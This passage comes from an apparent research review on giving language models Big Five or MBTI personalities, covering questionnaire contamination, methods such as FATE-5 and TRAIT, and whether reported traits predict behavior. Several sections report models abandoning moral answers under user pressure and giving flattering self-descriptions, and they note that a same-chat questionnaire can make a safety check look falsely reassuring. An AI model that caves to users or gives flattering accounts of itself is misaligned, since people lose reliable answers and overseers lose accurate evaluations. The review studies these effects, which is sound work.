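Some profiles should therefore be easier to set than others. For example, a calm, careful and agreeable assistant fits the usual pattern of traits in people, while a careful but blunt critic doesn't. Hoppe and colleagues chose a fairly hard case, since extraverts tend to be more agreeable and less neurotic than average. Their success is good evidence that the traits are partly independent, although they tuned the strengths for that profile.

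Cho and colleagues' conversations don't show whether an agent can match several trait targets at once. Each agent had a random target for all five traits, but raters judged only the trait that the topic was meant to bring out. An agent could have matched its extraversion target while missing the other four. Cho and colleagues did check how closely all five traits together matched their targets, but only through questionnaire answers. Sun and colleagues report their correlations one trait at a time. A more direct test would change one target, have readers rate all five traits in the resulting dialogue, and report how much the other four ratings changed.

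Independent control of the traits would be useful even to someone who wants them to be correlated. A social scientist simulating a population can draw profiles in which the traits correlate as they do in people, then set each agent to its profile. If the method adds its own correlations, the simulated population will have the wrong ones.

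## Do questionnaire scores show a trait or only practice on the test?

Cho and colleagues trained FATE-5, their soft-prompt method, on two personality questionnaires and tested it on two others. Its scores came much closer to the target profiles than those of any method they compared it with. The training could have given the model the chosen personality, or it could have only taught the model to answer this kind of test, as drilling past exam papers can raise a student's mark without teaching them much more of the subject.

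### How a score can rise without a broader change

A model may have learned a questionnaire in pretraining, because psychologists publish the items and scoring keys in papers and online. Prompts and later training data can also repeat or paraphrase the items. Li and colleagues' adjective prompt, for example, shared many words with the inventories they used. Developers can train a model on questionnaire answers, as Cho and colleagues did, or on descriptions of its own personality, as in Machine Mindset's self-awareness data. The test itself can also name a trait just before the question about it.

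Naming the trait in a prompt is enough to produce an extreme score in some models. In *Evaluating LLM Alignment under Big Five Personality Prompting*, Kao and Volkova (2026) told six models in one sentence that they had a high or low level of a trait, then gave them a 50-item inventory. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o Mini averaged 5.00 when told it was high in conscientiousness and 1.00 when told it was low, the two ends of the scale.

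Exposure during pretraining can't by itself explain a rise in scores after personality training, because it affects the model both before and after that training. But it can make the rise easier to produce, since a model that has already learned which answers count as extraverted needs only a slight indication of the target profile.

Rajput and colleagues added leaked questionnaire items to their essay training and found that such items don't always help. In FATE-5, by contrast, the model was trained to give the answers.

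### What models know about the inventories

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested what 21 models knew about four questionnaires, including the BFI and the Short Dark Triad. They set five tasks. A model had to:

- write out an item, given only the questionnaire's name and the item's number
- fill in an item's missing keyword
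- say which trait an item measures
- give the score that each answer option earns
- pick the answer that would earn a requested score

The score for the first task is how close the model's sentence came in meaning to the real item, with 1 as a perfect match. The table shows the BFI results. Its last two rows give average errors in points, so lower numbers mean more knowledge.

| Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | For comparison |
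|---|---|---|---|
| Write out the item | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.32 for a general description of the trait |
| Fill in the keyword | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.16 for the model at the 10th percentile |
| Name the trait | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.20 for guessing |
| Score the options | 0.41 | 0.00 | 1.60 for guessing |
| Hit a requested score | 0.37 | 0.00 | 1.73 for guessing |

Han and colleagues conclude that the BFI shows strong contamination. But only the first two tasks really test memory, and on those the average model showed little sign of having memorised the items. Across all four questionnaires, models' sentences matched the real items no better (0.31) than a general description of the trait did (0.32). The task is also hard, since a model could know every BFI item and still not know which is number 17. GPT-5 is the clear exception. It supplied the right keyword 84 percent of the time, even though context alone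 often can't identify a word such as "reserved" in "I see myself as someone who is reserved".

The other three tasks mostly test understanding. Anyone who knows what extraversion means can tell that "is talkative" measures it, even without having seen the BFI. The same knowledge is enough to pick an answer that earns a 5, because the prompt in that task named the trait and told the model to reverse the scoring where necessary. Near-perfect results show that a model *could* produce any score on request, but not that it does so when simply given the questionnaire. Han and colleagues leave the effect of contamination on the scores to future work.

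That effect is difficult to measure even for ordinary benchmarks, where leaked answers push the score in one direction. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024), an analysis of 13 benchmarks, found that contamination may inflate results much more than developers had reported, but also that contaminated examples are surprisingly hard to define. A personality inventory has no correct answers, so knowing it doesn't by itself raise or lower any trait score, but it helps a model reach whichever level a prompt or training run targets.

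### Answers computed from the target

Nobody has questionnaire answers from real people for every possible profile, so Cho and colleagues calculated them. They took each target score and worked backward through the scoring key to the answers that would produce it. If *p* is the target on a scale from 0 to 1, the answers on a five-point scale are

ordinary item: 1 + 4*p*, rounded to the nearest whole number

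reverse-keyed item: 5 − 4*p*, rounded to the nearest whole number

With an extraversion target of 75 out of 100, *p* is 0.75. The answer to "is talkative" is 1 + 3 = 4, and the answer to "tends to be quiet" is 5 − 3 = 2. The scoring key turns the 2 into a 4, so the average is 4, or 75 on the 100-point scale, which is the target used to compute the answers.

The calculation gives a person the same level of conscientiousness on every item, but real people are less uniform. Someone fairly high in conscientiousness may be very reliable and also quite untidy.

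Cho and colleagues computed answers to the BFI and the 120-item IPIP-NEO for 200 random profiles. They then trained FATE-5's encoder so that the language model would reply with the right digit. They call this part of the training the survey loss. It ran alongside the dialogue training for the last 2,700 of 3,000 steps. Each of those steps used at least eight items from one inventory, alternating between the two, so each BFI item came up at least 245 times on average.

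The held-out inventories were the BFI-2, a 60-item revision of the BFI, and the Ten-Item Personality Inventory (TIPI). Cho and colleagues presented the items in a conversational style that the training had not used, and compared the resulting scores with the targets for 25 random profiles. The recovery error (the root mean square difference, on a scale of 0 to 100) was 10.5 for Llama-3-8B, 8.9 for Gemma 2 9B and 12.4 for OLMo 2 13B. Always answering at the midpoint would give an error of about 28.9. Prompting gave errors between 18.0 and 25.4, and the other three methods did only slightly better than the midpoint, or worse.

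FATE-5 appears to have learned its training rule very well, since its errors are not far above the lowest the rule allows. The rule rounds every target to one of five answers, so a model that followed it perfectly on a five-point inventory such as the BFI-2 would still have an error of about 7.2. FATE-5's errors do not show whether it answers as a person with that profile would, because its training contained no answers from people. It also had an advantage in the comparison, since it was the only trained method that had practiced on questionnaires.

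### How new were the test items?

Cho and colleagues say their results measure transfer to unseen items, because neither test inventory appeared in training. But one of those inventories, the BFI-2, is a revision of the BFI, which did appear in training. In *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, Soto and John (2017) describe choosing its items from 110 candidates: the 44 original BFI items, 19 revised versions and 47 new ones.

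EMERGE's *Big Five Inventory-2* lists the 60 final BFI-2 items, and *Self Report Measures for Love and Compassion Research* reprints the original BFI. Nineteen items are identical in both, including "is talkative", "tends to be lazy" and "worries a lot". About 13 more are lightly reworded. For example, "starts quarrels with others" became "starts arguments with others", and "is a reliable worker" became "is reliable, can always be counted on". Just over half of the BFI-2 repeats or closely paraphrases items that FATE-5 had practised. Some of the other 28 may also be familiar, because Soto and John based their new candidate items partly on the International Personality Item Pool, the public collection behind the IPIP-NEO.

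The TIPI also overlaps with the BFI. Each TIPI item is a pair of descriptions, some of which Gosling, Rentfrow and Swann took from the BFI (*A very brief measure of the Big-Five personality domains*, 2003). For example, "reserved, quiet" and "disorganized, careless" each combine two BFI items. In people, TIPI and BFI scores for the same trait correlate at 0.77 on average.

Some overlap is unavoidable because two inventories for the same trait have to ask about similar things. Rote memorization is also less likely with FATE-5 than with most training. The encoder receives only the profile, so it produces the same soft prompt whichever item follows, and the frozen language model has to interpret each item. FATE-5 may well have done equally well on the 28 new items, but Cho and colleagues did not report those results separately. Their test therefore can't rule out inventory leakage, even though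 it used different questionnaires.

### When practice reaches the conversation

Practice on questionnaires also made the traits visible in dialogue that contained no questionnaire, which is the best evidence that it did more than teach the test. Without the survey loss, trait accuracy in dialogue fell from 75.3 to 51.3 percent, barely above guessing.

A likely reason is that the encoder learned from the questionnaire answers what its five input numbers mean. To make a frozen model agree that it is talkative, the encoder has to find a soft prompt that works like the words "you are talkative", and the model then writes that way. If so, training on the survey loss helps the encoder learn a good personality prompt. However, the result comes from one model and one training run, and Cho and colleagues did not test a version trained on the questionnaires alone.

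Results on Llama-3-8B show that other methods didn't need this practice. The table gives the correlation between target and questionnaire score as one trait moves from 0 to 100, first when the model had to answer with a single digit and then when the questions were conversational.

| Method | Correlation, digit | Correlation, conversational | Recovery error | Trait accuracy in dialogue, percent |
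|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.78 | 0.93 | 20.7 | 63.7 |
| Steering | 0.15 | 0.45 | 28.8 | 77.3 |
| PsychAdapter | −0.10 | 0.67 | 28.8 | 77.0 |
| DPG | 0.20 | 0.74 | 28.5 | 66.7 |
| FATE-5 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 10.5 | 75.3 |

Steering and PsychAdapter made the traits easiest to recognise in conversation, yet their questionnaire scores were no closer to the targets than neutral answers would have been. Prompting had the second-best questionnaire scores and the least recognisable traits. Questionnaire scores can therefore fail to reflect a trait that readers notice, and can also indicate one that they don't. PsychAdapter's correlation also rose from −0.10 to 0.67 when only the style of the questions changed, so testing it in one format would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

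In people, the two kinds of evidence agree much better. Soto and John had 184 students rated by someone who knew them well, usually a friend or romantic partner. The students' own BFI-2 scores correlated with these ratings at 0.56 on average. Psychologists trust self-report partly because of results like this, but researchers can't assume the same agreement for a model trained on the answers.

### Flattering answers and automatic agreement

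People tend to describe themselves favorably, and models also avoid agreeing with some unflattering items. In Kao and Volkova's tests, a model prompted to be low in agreeableness should have agreed with the item "insult people". Out of 100 runs, Gemma 2 failed to agree in 100, Claude 3 Haiku in 99, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite in 95 and GPT-4o Mini in 1. Gemma's average score for low agreeableness was still 1.33, close to the minimum, so the average alone doesn't show that it failed this item every time.

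The researchers found similar resistance on items about ability. Models prompted for low openness kept agreeing that they had a rich vocabulary or understood things quickly. These answers may be flattering, but they may also be accurate. A language model does have a rich vocabulary, and developers do train chat models not to insult people. The questionnaire can't separate the two explanations. Either way, a pleasant profile is easier to reach than an unpleasant one, so a study that trains only toward high agreeableness and low neuroticism tests its method only on the easier targets.

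Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Reverse-keyed items offset it fully only if a scale has as many of them as ordinary items. The BFI's openness scale has eight ordinary items and two reverse-keyed ones, so a model that answered 5 to everything would score (8 × 5 + 2 × 1) / 10 = 4.2 and look very open. On extraversion, which has five ordinary items and three reverse-keyed ones, it would score 3.5. Training that only made a model agree more often would therefore seem to raise both traits, openness more than extraversion. Soto and John gave every BFI-2 scale equal numbers of each kind, so a model that answered 5 to everything would score 3 on all five traits.

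### TRAIT's scenarios

Another remedy is to replace ratings with a forced-choice test, in which the respondent picks one of several options and so can't agree with all of them. If the options are equally flattering, this format also reduces the bias toward flattering answers. But when the options describe different traits, choosing one trait means passing over another, so the scores are partly relative. Cho and colleagues cite research in which a model's estimated personality differed substantially between this format and rating scales.

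In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) built TRAIT, an 8,000-item multiple-choice test of this general kind. They used GPT-4 to expand the 71 items of the BFI and the Short Dark Triad into 1,600 more specific descriptions. One description based on "I'm outgoing and sociable", for example, was a preference for sociable hobbies over solitary ones. GPT-4 then matched each description with five everyday situations from a large database. For each situation, it wrote a question and four answers, two that fit a high level of the trait and two that fit a low level.

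In one item, someone who walks to clear their mind finds that inviting friends makes the walks social instead of peaceful. The model can recommend walking alone, taking up a new solitary hobby, keeping the walks social, or taking a friend to a mindfulness class. The item contains no direct question about whether the model is outgoing, so having memorised the BFI would be little direct help, and a model that tends to say yes to everything would gain no advantage from it.

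Lee and colleagues compared TRAIT with the original inventories on eight models. The table shows, in percent, how often the models refused to answer and how often their answers changed for reasons unrelated to personality.

| | BFI | TRAIT, Big Five items |
|---|---|---|
| Refused when answering freely | 53.9 | 3.1 |
| Refused when given options | 30.8 | 0.0 |
| Changed with the instructions | 37.2 | 31.6 |
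| Changed with the order of options | 62.0 | 33.5 |
| Changed when the item was reworded | 22.9 | 24.5 |

Reversing the order of the options changed most BFI answers, which is a serious problem for studies that use only one order. TRAIT nearly halved the share of answers that changed and almost eliminated refusals, but it did not make the models less sensitive to rewording. Part of the improvement on option order may also come from how the answers are counted. Two random answers on a five-point scale differ 80 percent of the time, but two random TRAIT answers differ half the time if they count only as high or low. Seven of the eight models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and all are from 2024 or earlier, so current models may be more consistent on both tests.

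The models' choices also depended heavily on the situation. Across the five versions of one description, they usually picked the high option two or three times, and rarely all five times or not at all. A single scenario is therefore weak evidence about a model, and weaker than an average over thousands.

Scores on TRAIT could still reflect practice. In a sample of 200 items, two psychology professionals correctly identified which options were high and low in the trait 97.5 percent of the time. This confirms the labels, but it also means a model told to act extraverted can easily find the extraverted answer. The items are public, so future models may train on them. GPT-4 also wrote the items, so a model trained on its idea of extraversion might score well by sharing GPT-4's stereotypes.

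### What a clean test would require

A clean test of a trained trait would start by leaving the trait's name out of the prompt and giving the original model the same questions. This is simple when training changes the model's weights. FATE-5 can receive the profile only through its soft prompt, so its best available control is another method given the same questionnaire practice.

The test items should be written after the models' training data cutoff and checked against everything used in the personality training. A questionnaire with a different title can still reuse old items, as the BFI-2 does with items from the BFI. Researchers who have already used a related inventory can still report scores separately for repeated, reworded and new items. If the score rises on the repeated and reworded items but not on the new ones, the model has learned the items. Each scale should have equal numbers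 of ordinary and reverse-keyed items, and the model should be given them in several wordings, with the answer options in both orders.

To isolate the effect of practice, researchers could train four versions of a model: one on dialogue, one on questionnaire answers, one on both, and one on dialogue plus answers to an unrelated questionnaire, such as one about food. The last would show how much of the effect comes from getting used to rating scales. All four would take the new questionnaire and hold conversations, which readers who don't know the targets would rate on all five traits. Cho and colleagues' experiment already supplies the dialogue and combined versions. The version trained only on questionnaire answers would be the most informative addition, because any trait that readers noticed in its conversations would have to come from practice on the test.

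## Do models act on the traits they report?

A developer who sees a model score high on agreeableness will probably expect it to be cooperative in use. Several groups have tested such expectations by comparing models' questionnaire scores with behavioral measures. They used models as released or with a personality prompt, and did not train them on personality.

### How well traits predict behavior in people

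Even in people, a trait score is a weak guide to what someone will do in a particular situation. *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) combined 770 studies that related 51 traits to choices in six economic games, where each player's decisions affect how much money everyone gets. The correlations between traits and generous or cooperative choices ranged from −0.18 to 0.26. At 0.26, of two people picked at random, the one with the higher trait score would be more generous about 58 percent of the time.

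Whether a trait affects behavior also depends on the situation. Honesty-humility, which covers sincerity, fairness and lack of greed, was associated with generosity in games where a player could exploit someone else, but it made no difference for players who could only accept or reject another person's offer.

Questionnaires and laboratory tasks can give different results even when psychologists designed both to measure the same thing. In *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues (2019) gave 522 people 22 questionnaires and 37 tasks, many of them meant to measure self-control and related traits. The two kinds of measure were largely unrelated. The questionnaires modestly predicted real-life outcomes, while the tasks mostly did not. A model whose questionnaire answers don't match its choices in a task may therefore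 be no less consistent than a person.

### The Personality Illusion

The best-known test on models is *The Personality Illusion* by Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), a different group from the Han and colleagues who tested what models know about the inventories. They gave 12 instruction-tuned models the BFI and a self-regulation questionnaire, which together covered six traits. Six of the models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and the other six were much larger and included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B. The models then did four tasks, which gave five scores.

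| Task | What the model does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Card game | Decides how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over, where a bad card costs points and ends the game | Number of cards |
| Word association | Assigns words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two social groups | Strength of bias |
| Factual questions | Answers, rates its confidence, then rates its confidence in the same answer again | Overconfidence; change in confidence |
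| Moral dilemmas | Answers yes or no, then answers again after the user takes the opposite view | Share of answers changed |

For most combinations of trait and score, research on people suggested whether the score should rise or fall with the trait. Extraverts, for example, should turn over more cards, and agreeable respondents should give way to the user more often.

About 24 percent of the links between traits and scores were statistically significant. If traits and behavior were unrelated, only about 5 percent should be significant at the usual threshold, or 10 percent at the looser one the paper also marks, so the questionnaire answers did have some relation to behavior. But only 52 percent of the significant links ran in the direction found in people, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance, so knowing how a trait works in people did not help predict the direction of the relation.

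Han and colleagues also tried prompts such as "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate." They then checked how well a model's scores predicted whether it had received the prompt. With one style of prompt, a rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had the prompt by about 52 (coefficient 3.95). For giving way to the user, the multiplier was 1.03 (coefficient 0.03, p = 0.67). A prompt for self-regulation likewise raised self-reported self-regulation without clearly changing the number of cards a model turned over.

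The 0.03 comes from one of three prompt styles. Across all three, the coefficient for giving way ranged from −0.05 to 0.32. The highest was clearly significant and means that the odds of giving way rose by a factor of about 1.4. So at least one version of the agreeable prompt affected behavior, though far less than it affected questionnaire answers.

### How strong is the evidence?

The main weakness of Han and colleagues' analysis is that the variation it relies on is mostly noise. They tested each model with three nearly neutral system prompts (one was blank and another was "You are a helpful assistant"), three levels of randomness and three repeats. The resulting 27 sets of answers are much like those of one person taking the same test 27 times. Researchers who study people test whether extraverts take more risks than introverts, but Han and colleagues tested whether a model took more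 risks under the settings in which it happened to report slightly more extraversion. A model with a stable character that shows in everything it does could still fail this test, because its character would hardly vary between settings.

With only 27 observations, a real correlation will sometimes appear with the wrong sign. Treating the runs as independent, a true correlation of 0.2 would show the right sign about 84 percent of the time, and one of 0.1 about 69 percent. These figures are a fairer standard than 100 percent. The smaller Llama and Qwen models, at 43 to 50 percent, fall well short of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 64 percent, GPT-4o 68 percent and Qwen3 235B 82 percent, roughly what we would expect if their reported traits and behavior were correlated as weakly as people's are.

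That pattern suggests the link grows with scale, but the evidence is thin. Only Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance, and with 12 models there is roughly a one in four chance that at least one would do that well by luck. The pooled results for agreeableness are more persuasive. Among the six large models, higher agreeableness was significantly associated with giving way more often, less overconfidence and steadier confidence ratings, all in the direction expected from people. Among the small models, higher agreeableness was associated with giving way less often.

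Some of the tasks are also doubtful measures of the traits. The card game's prompt gives the number of good and bad cards and the value of each, then instructs the model to maximize its points. That problem has a best answer, so a model's choice may depend on its arithmetic as much as on its attitude to risk. In the moral dilemmas, a compassionate respondent might have good reason to keep the more compassionate answer when the user disagrees. The expectation that agreeable people give way comes partly from research on how people try to make a good impression in job interviews, a very different situation. Questionnaires and tasks that measure self-regulation barely correlate in people, so the self-regulation prompt's failure to change how models play the card game is weak evidence that anything is wrong with the models.

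### Asking about the behavior itself

In June 2026, much of the same team published *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They accept that the Big Five may be too broad to predict behavior on a single task, and they compared it with questions based on the theory of planned behavior, which holds that people's intentions about a specific act best predict whether they will do it. For the card game, a question might be whether the model intends to flip cards carefully. In people, such intentions correlate with behavior at about 0.47, compared with at most about 0.20 for broad traits.

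They tested 11 models on versions of the same four tasks. In one condition, the questions and the task were in the same chat. In the other, the task came in a new chat, so the model couldn't see its earlier answers. The table gives the average correlation between answers and behavior.

| Task | Big Five, same chat | Specific questions, same chat | Specific questions, separate chats |
|---|---|---|---|
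| Honesty about confidence | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving way to another opinion | 0.07 | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Models' Big Five scores did not reliably predict their behavior on the tasks, even when their questionnaire answers were still in the chat. Of 88 correlations between a trait and a task, three were significant, fewer than chance alone would produce, and two of those were in the opposite direction from expected. Questions about specific behaviors predicted those behaviors much better in the same chat, but for giving way, the correlation disappeared when the task was in a new chat.

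The disappearance occurred because the questionnaire had worked as an instruction. After filling it in, several models almost never changed their answers to the dilemmas. Without it, Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 changed their answers between 75 and 100 percent of the time. A safety team that asked a model about its independence and then tested it in the same chat would get a reassuring result that didn't apply to ordinary users, who don't start with a questionnaire.

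The correlations of 0.67 and 0.47 mostly measure whether a model's usual behavior fits the policy it approves of, so they don't prove that models match people. Each model answered two opposite versions of the questions, for example one about judging independently and one about deferring when unsure, and Kocielnik and colleagues reversed the behavioral score to fit the version. A model that endorses independence, rejects deference and never gives way can therefore get a high correlation even though its behavior never varies. The correlation across people instead depends on some people intending and doing more than others.

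On the word association task, the correlation was −0.59 in the same chat and −0.66 in separate chats. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people whose effort to suppress a bias makes it stronger. A simpler explanation is that the models endorsed unbiased answers but gave stereotyped ones regardless of the questionnaire, since their behavior on this task hardly changed between conditions. Either way, a developer who relied on the models' stated intentions would have misjudged the bias.

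When the researchers pooled the tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link between reported traits and behavior in separate chats. The link for Qwen3 235B, the most promising model in the earlier study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models one of 30 detailed characters to play made their answers more consistent between chats, but it didn't restore the link in any model that had lost it. For honesty, it weakened the link from 0.53 to 0.38.

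Contreras's questionnaire for language models didn't predict their behavior, but Kocielnik and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful about comparisons between models. They report that differences in self-reports between models go along with differences in behavior, and they suggest using questionnaires to help choose a model. However, the newest model they tested is from 2025, and the earlier study left out models that reason at length before answering, so it isn't safe to assume that either result holds for the models people use now.

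### Prompts that did change choices

In other experiments, a personality prompt changed a model's choices a great deal. Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpolative Decoding*, had a model play the dictator game, in which it divides $100 between itself and a coworker. They wrote two descriptions for each trait, one for each extreme. The method combines word scores much as Li and colleagues did for BIG5-CHAT, but both sets of scores come from the same model, one under the high description (A) and one under the low description (B):

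combined = A + λ × (A − B)

The model follows the high description when λ is 0 and the low one when λ is −1. Values in between blend the two, and values outside that range exaggerate one of them. The researchers can therefore adjust a trait's strength by changing λ, without writing a new prompt.

The amount given to the coworker correlated with λ at 0.74 for honesty-humility, 0.49 for agreeableness and −0.03 for emotionality, a trait related to neuroticism. Studies of people rank the three traits in the same order. The near-zero correlation for emotionality suggests that the method doesn't change the model's choices simply by disturbing it.

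The correlations are much larger than any in people, but the two aren't comparable. Yeh and colleagues set λ from −30 to 30 in steps of 10, so every setting except 0 exaggerated a description far beyond its literal meaning. The high description for honesty-humility also included "You never take advantage of others", which comes close to telling the model how to divide the money. The experiment shows that a model can apply such a description to a choice, but not that a questionnaire score would predict the choice.

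In *Assessing Social Alignment*, Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024) found equally large effects that often ran the wrong way. They used Serapio-García and colleagues' nine-level adjective prompts and checked that the models' questionnaire scores followed the requested level. They then tested the models in two classic experiments. One was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Models prompted to be more agreeable accepted more unfair offers, as agreeable people do. Models prompted to be more open accepted fewer, whereas more open people accept more. With every model except GPT-4, raising the requested level of a trait sometimes moved the choices backward.

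The other experiment was Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, in which an experimenter orders a "teacher" to give a "learner" stronger and stronger electric shocks. The table shows the average level at which the teacher withdrew.

| Model | No personality prompt | Least agreeable | Most agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 33.9 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 33.4 | 35.4 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.6 | 27.1 | 15.4 |

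Agreeable people in a similar experiment gave stronger shocks, presumably because they went along with the experimenter. The agreeable models stopped earlier and often wrote about remorse and the learner's welfare. Zakazov and colleagues suggest that the models treated agreeableness as a measure of how good or evil the teacher was. Both readings of the word are reasonable, since an agreeable person is cooperative as well as kind, but in this experiment a teacher could not both cooperate with the experimenter and be kind to the learner. Prompts for high and low conscientiousness made no significant difference.

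These experiments are limited evidence about behavior. In the Milgram test, the model was continuing a story about someone called "The Teacher", which is closer to writing a character than to making a decision. Another prompt was used to judge from the text whether the character had stopped. The human comparison for the ultimatum game comes from a single study in a doctoral dissertation, so the claim that openness has opposite effects in models and people is less certain than the finding that it had the same effect in all the models.

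The prompts that changed choices most were those that bore directly on the choice. "Never take advantage of others" suggests how to divide $100, and kindness is a reason to stop giving shocks. "Agreeable, supportive, compassionate" gives little guidance on whether to hold to a moral judgment when a user disagrees, and the effect there was small. A developer who wants a model to resist pressure from users should therefore describe that behavior in the prompt, then count how often the model gives way in chats without a questionnaire.

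## Does training a trait into the weights change decisions?

A personality prompt can change a model's tone without changing which of two lotteries it chooses. Training changes the weights used for every answer, so it might affect decisions that a prompt does not. Liu and colleagues tested this in SPACE, a set of experiments on four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model toward the thinking side of the MBTI and another toward the feeling side, then gave the copies tasks that never mentioned the trait.

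Liu and colleagues trained the models on replies from Machine Mindset's behavior data. They left out the self-awareness data, so they did not train any model to describe its own type. They stopped each run when the training loss levelled off, without looking at any questionnaire or task score, so they did not select the version with the strongest effect.

### Large changes in Llama, small ones in Qwen

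In one task, the model reads a question and an indirect reply, and decides whether the reply is a yes, a no, a conditional yes or unclear. For example, most readers would take "I carry hot sauce everywhere" as a yes to "Do you like spicy food?" In another task, the model receives a film recommendation and can accept it, reject it or ask for more information. In a travel task, it chooses between a faster, more expensive route and a slower, cheaper one. The table shows how often Llama 3.2 3B gave each response, in percent. "Untuned" means the model before personality training, and the last two columns show the untuned model with a personality prompt.

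| Response | Untuned | Thinking training | Feeling training | Thinking prompt | Feeling prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the feeling answer on the questionnaire | 63.0 | 39.1 | 82.6 | 8.7 | 93.5 |
| Calls an indirect reply unclear | 23.9 | 2.7 | 72.4 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| Asks for more about a film | 21.0 | 5.9 | 74.8 | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Picks the less familiar machine | 74.3 | 84.2 | 31.3 | 78.6 | 63.3 |
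| Picks the faster route | 31.9 | 32.4 | 0.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Training changed this model's behavior a lot. On indirect replies, the two kinds of training produced scores 70 points apart, while the two prompts produced scores less than 3 points apart. On the questionnaire, the prompts had the larger effect, with a gap of 85 points compared with 43 for training. A developer who used the questionnaire to compare prompting with training would have expected prompts to matter more everywhere.

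The other models changed less. The next table gives the difference between the Feeling model and the Thinking model in percentage points.

| Response | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the feeling answer on the questionnaire | 43.5 | 19.6 | 23.9 | 15.2 |
| Calls an indirect reply unclear | 69.7 | 57.6 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Asks for more about a film | 68.9 | 63.9 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
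| Picks the more familiar machine | 52.9 | 34.5 | 17.5 | 6.9 |
| Does not accept a travel proposal | 20.2 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Picks the lottery with more variable payoffs | 19.1 | 22.6 | 7.7 | −0.9 |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B moved by similar amounts on the questionnaire, 9 and 11 items out of 46. On indirect replies, the Llama models ended up nearly 58 points apart and the Qwen models about 5. The shift in self-report was therefore a poor predictor of how far a model's decisions shifted, even though both shifts came from the same training data.

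To test whether these differences could be due to chance, Liu and colleagues repeatedly swapped the two models' answers at random, keeping related questions together, and checked how often a gap as large appeared. They then applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when researchers run many tests. On the film, machine, travel-proposal and lottery tasks, 11 of the 16 differences between Feeling and Thinking models were significant. Of these tasks, only the machine task showed a significant difference in all four models. For indirect replies, all four differences were significant, although Qwen's were small.

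These tests account for chance in the choice of questions but not in the training, because Liu and colleagues trained each model once per preference, with one random seed. A second run might produce a Feeling model that asks questions 50 percent of the time instead of 75, and the published intervals don't include that variation.

The changes affected accuracy. People had labelled the correct reading of each indirect reply, and most replies had a fairly clear one. Thinking training raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on these replies from 58.5 to 70.5 percent, and Feeling training cut it to 23.6 percent. On a different task, judging whether a speaker is committed to a statement, Feeling training raised the same model's accuracy from 48.0 to 55.0 percent. So neither preference made the model better at interpreting language in general.

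General ability hardly changed. Across school science questions, yes-or-no reading questions and grade-school maths, 22 of 24 changes in accuracy were below 1.2 percentage points. The largest was a fall of 2.25 points on the reading questions, for the Thinking version of Llama 3.2 3B. The maths result is less reliable than the others. For Llama 3.2 3B, Liu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if any number in the reply matched the solution, and both trained versions scored about 78 percent. In another set of runs that counted only the last number, the Thinking version scored 35 percent and the Feeling version 13 percent. This gap suggests that the two versions end their replies differently, but it doesn't show that training damaged the model's arithmetic, because there is no score for the untuned model under the stricter rule.

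### How much survives an opposing prompt?

Liu and colleagues conclude that instructions don't readily override a trained preference. In the machine task, their main example, Feeling training lowered Llama 3.2 3B's choice of the less familiar machine from 74.3 to 31.3 percent, a drop of 43.0 points. Adding a Thinking prompt raised the Feeling model's rate to 66.3 percent. The untuned model chose that machine 78.6 percent of the time with the same prompt, so the prompt overrode most of the training effect but left a gap of 12.3 points, a little under a third of the original drop.

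How much survived depended on the task. Each figure compares the Feeling version of Llama 3.2 3B with the untuned model under the same conditions.

| Response | Effect of training, no prompt | Effect of training, both with a Thinking prompt | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for more about a film | +53.8 | +46.2 | 86% |
| Calls an indirect reply unclear | +48.5 | +29.9 | 62% |
| Picks the less familiar machine | −43.0 | −12.3 | 29% |
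| Picks the lottery with more variable payoffs | +15.3 | +1.5 | 10% |

Liu and colleagues report that, overall, 73.9 percent of 138 comparisons "retained" the trained preference, but their rule is loose. A comparison counts as retained if the trained model with the opposing prompt still differs from the untuned model in the original direction, however slightly. It also counts if training had not changed the response at all, which happened in 24 cases, for instance because both Llama models always took the earlier of two payments. Without those 24 cases, the share falls to 68 percent.

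The rule has a second fault, and correcting it helps Liu and colleagues' case. It compares a trained model that has a prompt with an untuned model that doesn't, so it mixes the prompt's effect with that of training. If a prompt lowers a response in every model, the trained model can fall below the unprompted baseline and count as "reversed", even if it differs from the prompted baseline as much as before. Giving both models the same prompt avoids this. On the indirect replies, films, machines and travel proposals, training had some effect in 30 cases, and in 27 of them the effect kept its direction when both models got the opposing prompt. Several of these effects were only a point or two, but a prompt seems to add its influence to that of training, and rarely cancels it. The questionnaire was the exception. With a Thinking prompt, the Feeling version of Llama 3.2 3B gave the feeling answer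 only 10.9 percent of the time, almost the same as the untuned model with that prompt.

### A trait, or a habit of the training replies?

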